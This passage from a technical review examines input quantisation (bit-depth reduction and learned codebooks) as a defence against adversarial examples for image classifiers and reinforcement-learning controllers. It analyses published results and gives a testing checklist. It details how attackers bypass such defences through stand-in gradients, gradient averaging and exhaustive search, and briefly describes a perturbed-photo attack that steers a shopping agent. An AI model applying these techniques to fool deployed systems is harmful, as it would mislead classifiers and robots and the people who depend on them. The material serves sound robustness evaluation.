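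A second experiment suggests that it had not. It tested a version of Xu and colleagues' detector that compares predictions for the original, rounded and smoothed images. To beat the detector on photographs, the attacker needed an average perturbation of 0.601, less than for rounding alone, although the task looks harder. This attack also used gradients from the smoothed image, which probably led it to perturbations that survive processing. The perturbed photographs had an average disagreement score of 0.168, below the 0.225 of the clean ones. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) also got past the detector on both datasets by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

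Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row carries the same information as rounding to evenly spaced levels, but its form is meant to stop the network from responding linearly to brightness. The original paper tested the encoding with an attack built for discrete inputs and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about eight 8-bit brightness levels, and 80% with adversarial training.

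Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. They attribute this to training against an attack that was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. There was already a warning sign in the original results, where perturbations computed on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access had left it at 80%.

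The same paper tests five transformations of photographs, including bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and bypasses those two with the identity stand-in. It gives no separate figure for bit-depth reduction. The strongest of the five had kept accuracy above 60% in its designers' tests, but accuracy fell to 0% in this one. Chen and colleagues also tested bit-depth reduction, using their weighted average, and found that the defence helped substantially on handwritten digits but not on photographs.

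### An adaptive attack can also be too weak

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against an attack designed for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen such defences using only known techniques and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the reported figure. They advise starting with plain gradient descent through the whole defence and adding complexity only if that fails. The loss should also be chosen so that increasing it always produces a stronger attack.

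One case shows how much the settings matter. The defence was a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, and its designers had attacked it with ten gradient steps, the usual number in control studies too. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Three times the step size | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
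| Three repetitions for each image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repetitions of that attack | 0% |

Another defence, closer to a quantiser, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output jumps when the ranking changes. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step of their attack. This reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it.

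They also point out that estimating slopes from differences in the output can succeed where exact gradients are zero, provided the two readings compared are far enough apart to fall on opposite sides of a quantisation edge. In the one-coordinate example, the readings 0.30 and 0.32 both become 0.2, so comparing them gives a slope of zero. The loss is 0.8 at 0.26 and 2.0 at 0.36, so comparing those readings gives an estimated slope of 12.

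Low precision inside the network did not help either. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a majority vote of three networks, two of which had coarsely rounded weights and internal values. Their attack took 100 steps on the average of the three outputs and reduced the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The defence's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget more than three times as large.

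### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of preprocessing defences have mostly concerned denoisers, but *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tests rounding. Its agent chooses one of five products from a picture of a shop page, and the attacker may change one product photo by up to 64 brightness levels. Rounding to three bits made little difference against an attacker who did not know about the defence. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% with rounding. Without any defence, it was at most 38.3%, because the agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages. With a denoiser that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount as rounding, accuracy under attack was 85.0%.

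The attacker succeeded without knowing the defence because it optimised the perturbations to work after random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. This is an easy substitute for knowing the defence, since a perturbation that works after many transformations is likely to work after one more.

Lin and colleagues then let the attacker optimise through the defence. JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3%, and the denoiser, on a slightly wider set of attacks, from 87.5% to 57.5%. They did not test three-bit rounding this way. JPEG compression is the most similar defence because it also rounds, though it rounds the strengths of patterns in the image instead of pixel values.

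Results for defences in general have changed little since 2018. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that every purification defence it studied collapsed against an attacker with full gradient access, and that adversarial training held up better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence. It lists adversarial training among the defences that have held up, but notes that the method scales poorly with model size and reduces clean accuracy. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that testing a defence without attacks tailored to it often overestimates its robustness.

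### The defenders' case

Luu and colleagues argue that transformations without usable gradients make it hard for an attacker to get around the defence. The identity stand-in weakens this argument, since it adds only one pass through the quantiser to each step of the attack. Athalye and colleagues also reject the idea that a slower attack makes a defence more robust, because a harmful image still exists even if finding it takes ten seconds instead of one.

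That reply is less convincing when the target is a robot. An attacker on Walker2d has 0.008 seconds to choose each false observation. Averaging 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, as in the attack on the jumping network, takes two million gradient computations per input and is far too slow. But the attacker can do the heavy computation beforehand by training a network that produces each perturbation in a single pass. The quantiser then makes the preparation take more computation without slowing the attack itself.

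The other argument is that some attackers do not know about the defence. *FlowPure* makes a similar point when it questions whether white-box tests should be the main benchmark. A grey-box result is useful if the defender states this assumption and has reason to believe it. The assumption is plausible when a private quantiser protects a publicly available model, but less so for a robot whose codebook and policy sit in the same software, because an attacker who copies one can probably copy the other.

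*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), includes a category for attackers who know the type of defence but not its settings. Such an attacker could average gradients over several likely bin widths, or fit a codebook to recorded observations. Keeping a denoiser secret may not protect it for long either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that perturbations optimised against one purifier often work against others.

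### A checklist for quantised controllers

1. Freeze the policy and codebook before testing, and attack through the quantiser with the identity stand-in. If the defender later changes the codebook, the attacks have to be run again on the new one. Report the grey-box result separately.

2. Vary the step size, the number of steps and the starting points until more effort no longer lowers the return. Ten steps may be too few. Keep the most harmful observation from each search, and include starts outside the original cell.

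3. Add a search that needs no gradients. For bit-depth reduction, the tester can sometimes try every output the attacker can reach. At the bin widths and budgets that Luu and colleagues used, each Walker2d reading can reach two levels, which gives 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations per observation. Hopper has 2,048 and Inverted Pendulum 28,561, but Ant has far too many. For a whole-vector codebook, the tester can move every coordinate by ε towards each nearby quantisation point in turn and record where the real quantiser puts the result.

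4. Train an attacker by reinforcement learning with the quantiser in place. It needs no gradient through the quantiser and, unlike an exhaustive search of single observations, it can plan over a whole episode.

5. Increase ε until the return collapses. A useful reference is the return when the policy receives the same fixed observation at every step. Once the budget covers the whole range of the readings, the attacker can always report that observation, so a higher return under attack means that the attack is failing. The return should also never rise as ε grows, apart from random variation.

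6. Compute the tolerance radius of each recorded observation. Suppose 20% have a radius above ε and are therefore safe, but the attack fails to change the action on 90%. The other 70% may be safe, or a better attack may succeed on them.

7. Run every attack from the same initial states and take the worst result for each state before averaging. Athalye and colleagues recommend this for images, because different attacks succeed on different inputs. In control, average several episodes per state first, so that an unlucky episode doesn't count as a successful attack.

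8. Compare defences at equal clean performance. Coarser quantising can buy robustness with clean return, so a comparison at arbitrary settings may only show which defence gave up more. In the shop experiment, JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy under the grey-box attack at a clean cost of 3.0 points, and 68.3% at a stronger setting that cost 7.5 points. For a controller, choose the bin width and the codebook size so that the clean returns match, and then compare the returns under attack.

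## Results in control tasks

Most of the evidence on quantised controllers comes from two studies that Luu and colleagues published in 2024. The August study covers bit-depth reduction and whole-vector codebooks, and the October study covers per-coordinate codebooks. Both use SAC agents in the same five simulated tasks. As of October 2026, nobody else seems to have replicated either study, so the numbers below depend on one group's agents and attacks.

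### Learned points for each sensor

In the October study, Luu and colleagues scored each agent by attacking it at increasing perturbation budgets, averaging its return over 50 episodes at each budget, rescaling the returns to a common range and taking their mean. This score doesn't show at which budget an agent starts to fail. For example, an agent with rescaled returns of 100, 80, 40 and 20 at four budgets scores 60, and so does one with 75, 70, 55 and 40.

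The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs and three attacks (Random, Action Diff and Min Q). "Penalty" is the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

| Task | No defence | Bit-depth reduction | Learned points | Learned minus bit-depth | Penalty | Penalty and learned points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 55.7 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 8.0 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| Hopper | 46.1 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 2.1 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
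| Ant | 44.8 | 44.7 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Reacher | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 0.5 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 72.5 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 5.7 | 83.6 | 85.8 |

On average, learned quantisation scores about 11 points higher than no defence and 5 points higher than bit-depth reduction. Reacher adds little to the comparison, because even the undefended agent scores 96.5. In Hopper, the gap of 2.1 points between the two quantisers is within the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 3 to 6 points under Action Diff and Min Q.

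Random noise makes up a third of each score, and under it the two quantisers scored almost the same in every task except Ant. The average gap was 7.9 points under Action Diff and 4.8 under Min Q. The largest gap was in Walker2d under Action Diff, where learned points scored 65.4 and bit-depth reduction 48.6, with standard deviations of 8 and 6. I think this is good evidence that the learned quantiser did better there, but we can't tell from it whether the reason was where the points lay or how coarse each quantiser was.

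The paper doesn't say how Action Diff and Min Q handled the quantiser. The attacks may have ignored it or used the straight-through estimate. They probably didn't use its true gradient, since that is zero almost everywhere and the search would then do about as much harm as Random. In Walker2d, the agent with learned points scored 88.9 under Random but only 50.9 under Min Q, so the search clearly found more harmful perturbations. The scores could still be grey-box, and a better-informed attacker might lower them.

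Luu and colleagues also trained agents in Walker2d and Ant without the scale that speeds up codebook updates as the agent improves. These agents had lower clean returns at the end of training, which the researchers take as evidence that the scale matters.

### Combining learned points with robust training

The smoothness penalty alone did better than learned points alone in four tasks, though by only 0.2 in Walker2d. It also increased training time more, by 48% in Walker2d compared with 5% for learned points. Combining the two raised the average score by 2.9 points over the penalty alone. Adding bit-depth reduction to the penalty instead raised it by only 0.7.

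Inverted Pendulum is the exception. Under Min Q, the undefended agent scored 69.3, the agent with the penalty 62.5, and the agent with both the penalty and learned points 59.8. Learned points without the penalty scored 95.0. Luu and colleagues suggest that the penalty itself lowers the score in this task and that the quantiser lowers it further. The drop from 62.5 to 59.8 is small relative to a standard deviation of 7.4, so it is safer to conclude that the penalty cancelled nearly all of the quantiser's benefit against Min Q. This does not show in the overall score because the combination did better than the penalty alone under Action Diff (97.8 against 88.3).

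### Agents trained on recordings

To train agents from a fixed dataset, Luu and colleagues used TD3+BC, an algorithm that keeps the new policy close to the recorded actions. Learned quantisation points raised the score from 59.3 to 67.2 in Walker2d, from 39.6 to 41.4 in Hopper and from 64.6 to 67.5 in Ant. The average gain was 4.2 points, compared with 10.4 for the same three robots when the agents learned by acting.

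One would expect a smaller gain if the new policy visits states that the recordings lack. But these results may still slightly overstate the gain, because Luu and colleagues tried several codebook sizes on each dataset (five for Hopper) and reported the best score. The highest of five noisy scores tends to show an improvement even when codebook size makes no difference. With the penalty already in use, learned quantisation points raised the score by 7.1 in Ant and 2.6 in Walker2d, and lowered it by 0.1 in Hopper. This experiment didn't include bit-depth reduction, so it can't show whether learning the points was worthwhile.

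### Two Atari games

In the Atari experiments, the observation is an image, and the agent learns the value of each available move with the Double DQN algorithm. The attack is a ten-step gradient search. RADIAL is a robust training method. The table gives mean game scores over ten runs.

| Agent | Freeway, clean | Freeway, ε = 3/255 | Freeway, ε = 5/255 | Pong, clean | Pong, ε = 5/255 | Pong, ε = 10/255 |
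|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 33.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 14.7 | −21.0 |
| Learned points, K = 4 | 33.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 | 21.0 | 20.4 | −20.3 |
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.8 |
| RADIAL and bit-depth reduction | 33.9 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| RADIAL and learned points | 33.9 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

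The undefended agent's clean Pong score, printed as −21, is almost certainly a misprint for 21.0. A score of −21 means losing every point, and the same algorithm scored about 21 with either quantiser. If the figure is correct, the undefended agent never learned the game, so its scores under attack are meaningless.

Quantising clearly helps in Freeway, where the undefended agent scores zero at the smaller budget, but learning the points has no clear benefit over bit-depth reduction. The two methods score 28.1 and 27.8 at 5/255, with standard errors of 1.7 and 0.7. The gap in Pong at 5/255 looks larger, but the standard error for bit-depth reduction is 5.5. Learned points have a clear advantage only when combined with RADIAL in Pong at 10/255, where they keep a perfect score while bit-depth reduction falls to 16.5, with a standard error of 0.9.

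Both kinds of quantiser suit these games. The screens are mostly flat areas in a few colours, so the pixel values are clustered. The perturbation budgets are also small compared with the quantisation cells. Four evenly spaced levels between 0 and 255 would be 85 apart, and a perturbation of 5 would change the quantised values only of pixels within 5 of a cell boundary.

### Whole-vector codebooks

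In the August experiments, Luu and colleagues fixed one budget per task and ran all five attacks, first in a grey-box and then in a white-box setting. They trained five agents per method and evaluated each over 50 episodes. An attacker who knows about the quantiser can still use the grey-box attack, so the table reports the worst average return over both settings. It also includes robust agents trained with either the smoothness penalty or PA-ATLA, a method from Sun and colleagues that alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker against it. Each entry gives the clean return, then the worst return under attack.

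| Task and budget | No defence | Bit-depth reduction | Whole-vector codebook | Penalty | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.15 | 6859 / −962 | 6543 / 719 | 4785 / 4103 | 6626 / 1021 | 5469 / 2986 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3476 / 1028 | 3516 / 1521 | 3253 / 2369 | 3652 / 2504 | 3449 / 2521 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 6242 / 1782 | 6266 / 4019 | 5455 / 4823 | 5895 / 4505 | 4178 / 2248 |
| Inverted Pendulum, 0.3 | 1000 / 89 | 1000 / 223 | 1000 / 597 | – | – |
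| Reacher, 1.0 | −3.68 / −32.31 | −3.76 / −27.37 | −4.46 / −19.02 | – | – |

The whole-vector codebook shows both its largest benefit and its largest loss of clean return on Ant. It lowers the clean return by 30%, but the agent still scores 4103 under white-box PA-AD, the most harmful attack. Bit-depth reduction lowers the clean return by only 5%, but the agent scores 719 under the same attack, less than the roughly 1000 points it would collect for staying upright if it stood still.

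In Walker2d, Luu and colleagues report a higher white-box average for bit-depth reduction (5361.8) than for the whole-vector codebook (5283.2), but their average includes the clean return. Over the five attacks alone, the codebook has the higher average (5249, against 5181 for bit-depth reduction). The difference is trivial either way. The worst cases differ more, at 4019 for bit-depth reduction and 4823 for the codebook, although the standard deviation for bit-depth reduction under PA-AD is 1558.

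The paper's headline figures come from the same averages. The whole-vector codebook improves on no defence by 55% in the grey-box setting and 50% in the white-box setting, while bit-depth reduction improves on no defence by 31% and 20%. Knowing about the quantiser therefore helps the attacker more against bit-depth reduction than against the codebook. Under PA-AD in Walker2d, the return with bit-depth reduction falls from 5968 to 4019 when the attacker accounts for the rounding. In Inverted Pendulum it falls from 789 to 223, only slightly above the undefended agent's 188.

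The whole-vector codebook does much better than robust training in Ant and slightly worse in Hopper. In Walker2d its worst return is 318 higher than that of the agents with the penalty, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either. Luu and colleagues report averages over the three robots, again with clean returns included, of 4216.1 for the codebook, 4196.1 for the penalty and 3823.6 for PA-ATLA. The PA-ATLA figure is harder to interpret because its agents have no Q function, so they weren't attacked with Min Q and must have learned with a different algorithm from SAC.

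In Reacher, all of these agents fail under attack. The arm loses points for its distance from the target and for using large torques. From the length of the arm and the area where targets appear, I estimate that an arm that never moved would score about −12 over an episode. The worst score with the whole-vector codebook is even lower, at −19.02. The quantiser seems to limit how wildly the arm moves, but the agent no longer reaches for the target effectively.

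### The white-box attacks were sometimes weaker

Against the whole-vector codebook, white-box Action Diff did less damage than the grey-box version in four of the five tasks, although a better-informed attacker should do at least as much damage. In Reacher, the return was −15.83 under the white-box attack and −19.02 under the grey-box attack. In Walker2d, the white-box return was 5560, above both the grey-box return of 5400 and the clean return of 5455. Some of these differences are within the noise. But PA-AD did more damage in all five tasks when it took the codebook into account, and Min Q and Robust Sarsa did so in four each.

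Action Diff would produce this pattern because, with the quantiser in place, its search has no gradient to follow until the false observation leaves the original cell. The grey-box version ignores the quantiser, so it doesn't stall in the same way. The white-box Action Diff results for the whole-vector codebook therefore provide little evidence about how robust that codebook is.

The step size is another problem. Luu and colleagues ran the gradient attacks for ten steps of 0.1 in every task, although the budget varies from 0.05 in Walker2d to 1.0 in Reacher. If each step follows the sign of the gradient, as is usual, the first step in Walker2d takes a reading to the edge of its permitted box, and every later step either leaves it there or moves it to the opposite edge, so the search skips all the values in between. In Reacher, the ten steps add up to exactly 1.0, so a reading reaches the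 edge only if they all go in the same direction.

Nobody has yet shown how much further the returns would fall if the attacks used more, smaller steps and random starts. PA-AD limits this problem because its attacker learns from whole episodes, so I trust the Ant result more than the others. But PA-AD trained with a single set-up can also be weaker than the strongest attack.

### Bins too narrow for the usual explanation

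Luu and colleagues say bit-depth reduction works because a reading and its perturbed version may fall into the same bin if ε isn't too large. This cannot be the main reason for the gains they report, because 2ε is at least as large as the bin width w in every task, so practically every reading is within ε of a bin edge.

| Task | 2ε/w | Largest change from rounding, as a share of ε | Widths they tried above 2ε |
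|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6 | 17% | none |
| Hopper | 1 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 100% | 0.15 and 0.2 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 12 | 8% | none |
| Reacher | 5 | 20% | none |

Rounding moves a reading by at most half a bin, which is 0.025 in Inverted Pendulum, while the attacker can move it by 0.3. The policy therefore receives almost exactly the false reading that the attacker chose. Yet in the white-box setting, bit-depth reduction raised the return from 638 to 934 under the Action Diff attack and from 736 to 946 under the Min Q attack.

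In this task, the agent probably kept 934 of 1000 points mainly because the attack was weak. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 0.2 radians, so a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker report any lean to the left as a lean to the right. The attack most likely did not make full use of this budget, whereas PA-AD left the agent with only 223 points.

Retraining is a second possible explanation. The agents used with the quantiser were trained on rounded readings and may have learned to respond less sharply to small changes. This could explain part of the gain in Ant, where the return under PA-AD rose from −962 to 719 even though rounding can undo at most a sixth of any perturbation. An easy way to separate the two effects would be to train an agent on rounded readings, then attack it with the rounding switched off. If it does just as well, the protection comes from training and the quantiser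 could be removed. The reverse test would add rounding to an agent trained without it.

The results for Hopper and Walker2d are less clear. When the bin width w equals 2ε, the attacker can push each reading across only the nearer edge of its bin. For example, the attacker can make a knee angle in the lower half of its bin look one bin smaller, but not larger. This restricts the attacker's choice of false postures, although the calculation for evenly spread data shows no reduction in the average push. The restriction may account for some of the gain in Walker2d.

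### Replacing false readings with familiar ones

A whole-vector codebook keeps the policy's inputs close to postures from training, because each quantisation point is an average of similar training observations. If an attacker reports a bent knee together with a torso angle that never occurs with it, the quantiser replaces the combination with a familiar one. Bit-depth reduction rounds each reading separately, so it would pass the impossible posture on.

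This fits the large difference between the two quantisers in Ant, where the attacker can shift 111 readings at once. But Ant may be a special case. Of its 111 readings, 84 are contact forces, and in some versions of the simulator a fault kept all of them at zero. If that happened here, an undefended network's weights on those readings would never have been usefully trained, and an attacker could exploit them. Every point in a whole-vector codebook would have zeros for those readings. Adding 0.15 to all 84 would increase the distance to every point equally, so the quantiser would remove the whole perturbation, while bit-depth reduction with bins of 0.05 would pass it on in full.

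Repeating the Ant experiment without the contact forces would settle this. It would also be useful to compare quantisation with a defence that removes unfamiliar combinations without rounding. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) includes one such defence, principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the training observations vary most. If this protected Ant as well as half a million quantisation points do, the discrete codebook would be unnecessary.

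### Choosing K and the bin width

Each study tested different levels of coarseness. In October, Luu and colleagues compared per-coordinate codebooks of 8, 16 and 32 points in Walker2d and five sizes from 6 to 32 in Reacher. The 32-point codebooks gave little protection, and the smallest ones reduced the clean return. In August, Luu and colleagues varied the bin width in Hopper. With w = 0.05, the agent was about as vulnerable as an undefended one, and very wide bins sharply reduced the clean return.

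With whole-vector codebooks, by contrast, robustness in Reacher was similar at every size Luu and colleagues tried, from 50,000 to 500,000 points. Even the smallest of these is large for a run of 200,000 steps. A codebook of a few hundred or a few thousand points would be a more informative test, because the clean return has to fall once the codebook is small enough.

For a new task, a reasonable procedure is to start coarse and refine only as far as the clean return requires:

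1. Train several agents without a quantiser and decide how much clean return you can afford to lose, say 5%.
2. Start with about eight learned points per coordinate, or with a bin width of 4ε. At 4ε, half of the evenly spread readings of one sensor are out of the attacker's reach.
3. Train again with more points or narrower bins until the clean return is acceptable.
4. Attack the two or three coarsest acceptable settings at a range of budgets, and choose between them at the budget that you expect to face.
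5. Train new agents with the chosen setting and report their results, so that luck in the search doesn't carry over into the final figure.

Step 2 can immediately rule out evenly spaced levels. In Inverted Pendulum, a bin width of w = 4ε is 1.2 radians, so with a level at zero, every lean up to 0.6 radians would round to zero. The episode ends at 0.2 radians, so the agent would never observe the pole leaning. The same happens at w = 2ε. Any bin width narrow enough for the agent to balance the pole is much too narrow to block a perturbation of 0.3 radians.

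A full set of attacks on every candidate takes a lot of computing. It takes less to measure the distance after quantising on recorded observations, at the same budget for every candidate, and discard settings where that distance is large. In the October study, this distance had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99 with the loss of return, over three robots and two attacks.

The choice in step 4 also depends on how often attacks happen. In Walker2d, bit-depth reduction's clean return is 811 higher than the whole-vector codebook's, and its worst return is 804 lower. If return is all that matters, the codebook is the better choice only when more than half of the episodes are under the worst attack. In Ant, the codebook gives a higher average return than no defence once about 29% of episodes are under attack. For a real robot the threshold could be much lower, since a fall may do far more harm than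 the lost return reflects.

### Newer attacks and defences

Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents have advanced since 2024. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one that matches or exceeds the performance of mainstream attacks on Atari games, simulated robots and a football game. A quantised controller deployed now should be tested against recent attacks such as this one as well as the five above.

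Newer attacks also distribute the perturbation differently. In an experiment with a four-wheeled robot, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a perturbation concentrated on what lies ahead disrupts navigation more than one spread evenly over all directions. This matters for quantisers because both 2024 studies give every reading the same limit. In Walker2d, the 17 allowed shifts of 0.05 add up to 0.85. If the limit applied to the total instead, an attacker could move eight readings by a whole bin of 0.1 each in the most harmful direction, and rounding would not protect those eight.

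*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that recent defences for image observations look strong mainly because the usual attacks are weak. An attack that limits the change to each pixel can hardly alter what a picture shows, even when the limit is large. Its attack, SHIFT, produces false observations without that limit, using a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The criticism applies to the Atari results above, which use only a ten-step search within a pixel limit. If an attacker redraws the Pong screen with the ball somewhere else, the quantiser will keep the ball where the attacker put it, because a codebook that erased such differences would make the game unplayable.

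Training against an attacker remains one of the most widely studied defences, according to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. It has been difficult to combine with algorithms such as SAC that learn from stored experience. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* that the most harmful attacker depends on the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. They replace the separately trained attacker with a soft constraint in the optimisation, which lets the agent prepare for long-term attacks without extra training in the environment. An agent of this kind would be a fairer comparison for a quantised SAC agent than PA-ATLA was, since both could use the same algorithm and number of training steps.

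## Results in image classification

Images are harder for a quantiser than sensor readings because even a small CIFAR-10 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, while a Walker2d observation has 17.

### Rounding against an attacker who does not know about it

Xu and colleagues applied bit-depth reduction to the inputs of three existing classifiers without retraining them. They ran up to eleven grey-box attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1000 classes. The table gives the average accuracy over the attacks.

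| Images | Rounding | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.43% | 13.00% |
| MNIST | 1 bit | 99.33% | 62.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| ImageNet | none | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits | 69.40% | 30.56% |
| ImageNet | 4 bits | 68.00% | 52.11% |

Rounding reduces clean accuracy only slightly in image classification, but its benefit depends heavily on the attack. On MNIST, one-bit rounding restored the right answer for every digit under two attacks that keep every pixel change small, but for none under two attacks that change a few pixels drastically. The rounding threshold is 0.5, so a change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, while a change from black to white always does.

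On ImageNet with four bits, accuracy was 66% under an attack that searches for the smallest harmful perturbation, but only 4% under an ordinary multi-step gradient attack. Xu and colleagues measured an average largest pixel change of 0.004 for the gradient attack and 0.006 for the other, with similar Euclidean sizes, which doesn't support their suspicion that the gradient attack makes larger changes on ImageNet. The classifier's confidence in its wrong answers may explain more of the gap. It was 99.7% under the gradient attack and 90.3% under the other, so rounding had to change the output more to correct it.

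An adversarially trained classifier can also use rounded inputs. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, Xu and colleagues measured 14.84% accuracy with adversarial training alone, 87.60% with one-bit rounding alone and 94.21% with both. The adversarial training used a budget of 0.3, which partly explains its low accuracy at 0.4.

### Comparing predictions to detect an attack

Xu and colleagues' detector measures how much the predictions for the original and processed images disagree by adding up the absolute differences between their class probabilities. With two classes, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) give a score of 1.4, and the maximum is 2. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for tuning scored above it. When they combine several kinds of processing, the detector uses the highest score.

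| Images | Detection with the best bit depth alone | Detection with the best combination | False alarms with the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3% (1 bit) | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.6% (4 bits) | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 75.1% (3 bits) | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Every combination also includes median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small block around it. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone detected 83.6% of successful attacks, and adding rounding and a second kind of smoothing raised this by less than one percentage point. The headline detection rates for colour photographs therefore mostly measure the effect of smoothing.

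A companion note by Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, uses only smoothing. It reports detection accuracy across clean and perturbed images of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 detector raised a false alarm on 20% of clean images.

These detection rates apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on MNIST, which succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on pixel changes. When they then clipped each change to at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. This is a weak test of the 0.3 limit, because an attacker under that limit would search within it from the start.

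### Even levels and learned colours in a white-box test

Chen and colleagues used their white-box attack to compare evenly spaced levels with learned codebooks on five datasets. On four of them, they also retrained the classifiers on quantised images.

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3, an ordinary classifier scored 99.17% on clean digits and 0% under attack. Quantising the pixels to two evenly spaced levels raised its accuracy under attack to 75.39%, and using two learned points raised it to 75.35%. Retraining raised both to 80.91%, with clean accuracy still around 99%. Learning the points made almost no difference because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, where the evenly spaced levels already are.

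For colour photographs, codebook size has a different meaning in each method. Eight evenly spaced levels per channel allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colours, while a learned codebook of size 300 contains 300 colours. The next table gives the number of available colours for each method, with CIFAR-10 results for ordinary classifiers after retraining, under a perturbation budget of two brightness levels out of 255.

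| Codebook | Colours available | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 million | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| 16 even levels per channel | 4096 | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| 8 even levels per channel | 512 | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 2 even levels per channel | 8 | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| Learned | 500 | 93.53% | 19.81% |
| Learned | 300 | 94.40% | 20.50% |
| Learned | 100 | 92.80% | 23.90% |
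| Learned | 10 | 81.60% | 43.40% |

With 500 learned colours, accuracy under attack is lower than with eight even levels, but clean accuracy is higher. A fair comparison should use the same clean accuracy for both methods. At clean accuracies of about 81% and 93%, the two methods are almost equally accurate under attack. For example, the 100-colour codebook scored 23.90% under attack, and linear interpolation between the results for 8 and 16 even levels gives about 24% at the same clean accuracy.

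The 300-colour codebook looks better than 16 even levels, since its accuracy under attack is nearly seven points higher and its clean accuracy is similar. But it also beats the 500-colour codebook on both measures, which suggests some luck. Its scores are whole tenths of a percent, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues having tested it on 1000 images. If they did, the standard error would be about 0.7 points for clean accuracy and 1.3 for accuracy under attack.

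Retraining contributed much of the benefit. With eight evenly spaced levels, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 83.66% to 92.27% on clean images and from 9.12% to 28.13% under attack.

Most attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeed after quantisation to eight levels, although the attacker can change each value by at most two brightness levels and the quantisation levels are 36 apart. If the values were evenly spread, a change of two could push only 11% of them across a rounding boundary. But an image has 3,072 values, so the attacker could still move about 340 of them by 36 brightness levels each.

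Learned quantisation points have their clearest advantage on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. At ε = 0.1, a retrained classifier with two evenly spaced levels scored 86.44% on clean images and 41.41% under attack. With two points chosen by k-medoids, it scored 87.86% and 51.53%. The greedy algorithm did no better than even spacing. Its results before retraining were identical to those for evenly spaced levels, so it had probably picked the same two points, black and white.

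### A one-step attack on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues report a small advantage for learned colours on ImageNet too. The ordinary classifier scored 94.5% on clean images and 27.5% under attack with a budget of one brightness level. Eight evenly spaced levels gave 88.1% and 30.8%, and 300 learned colours gave 89.3% and 34.8%.

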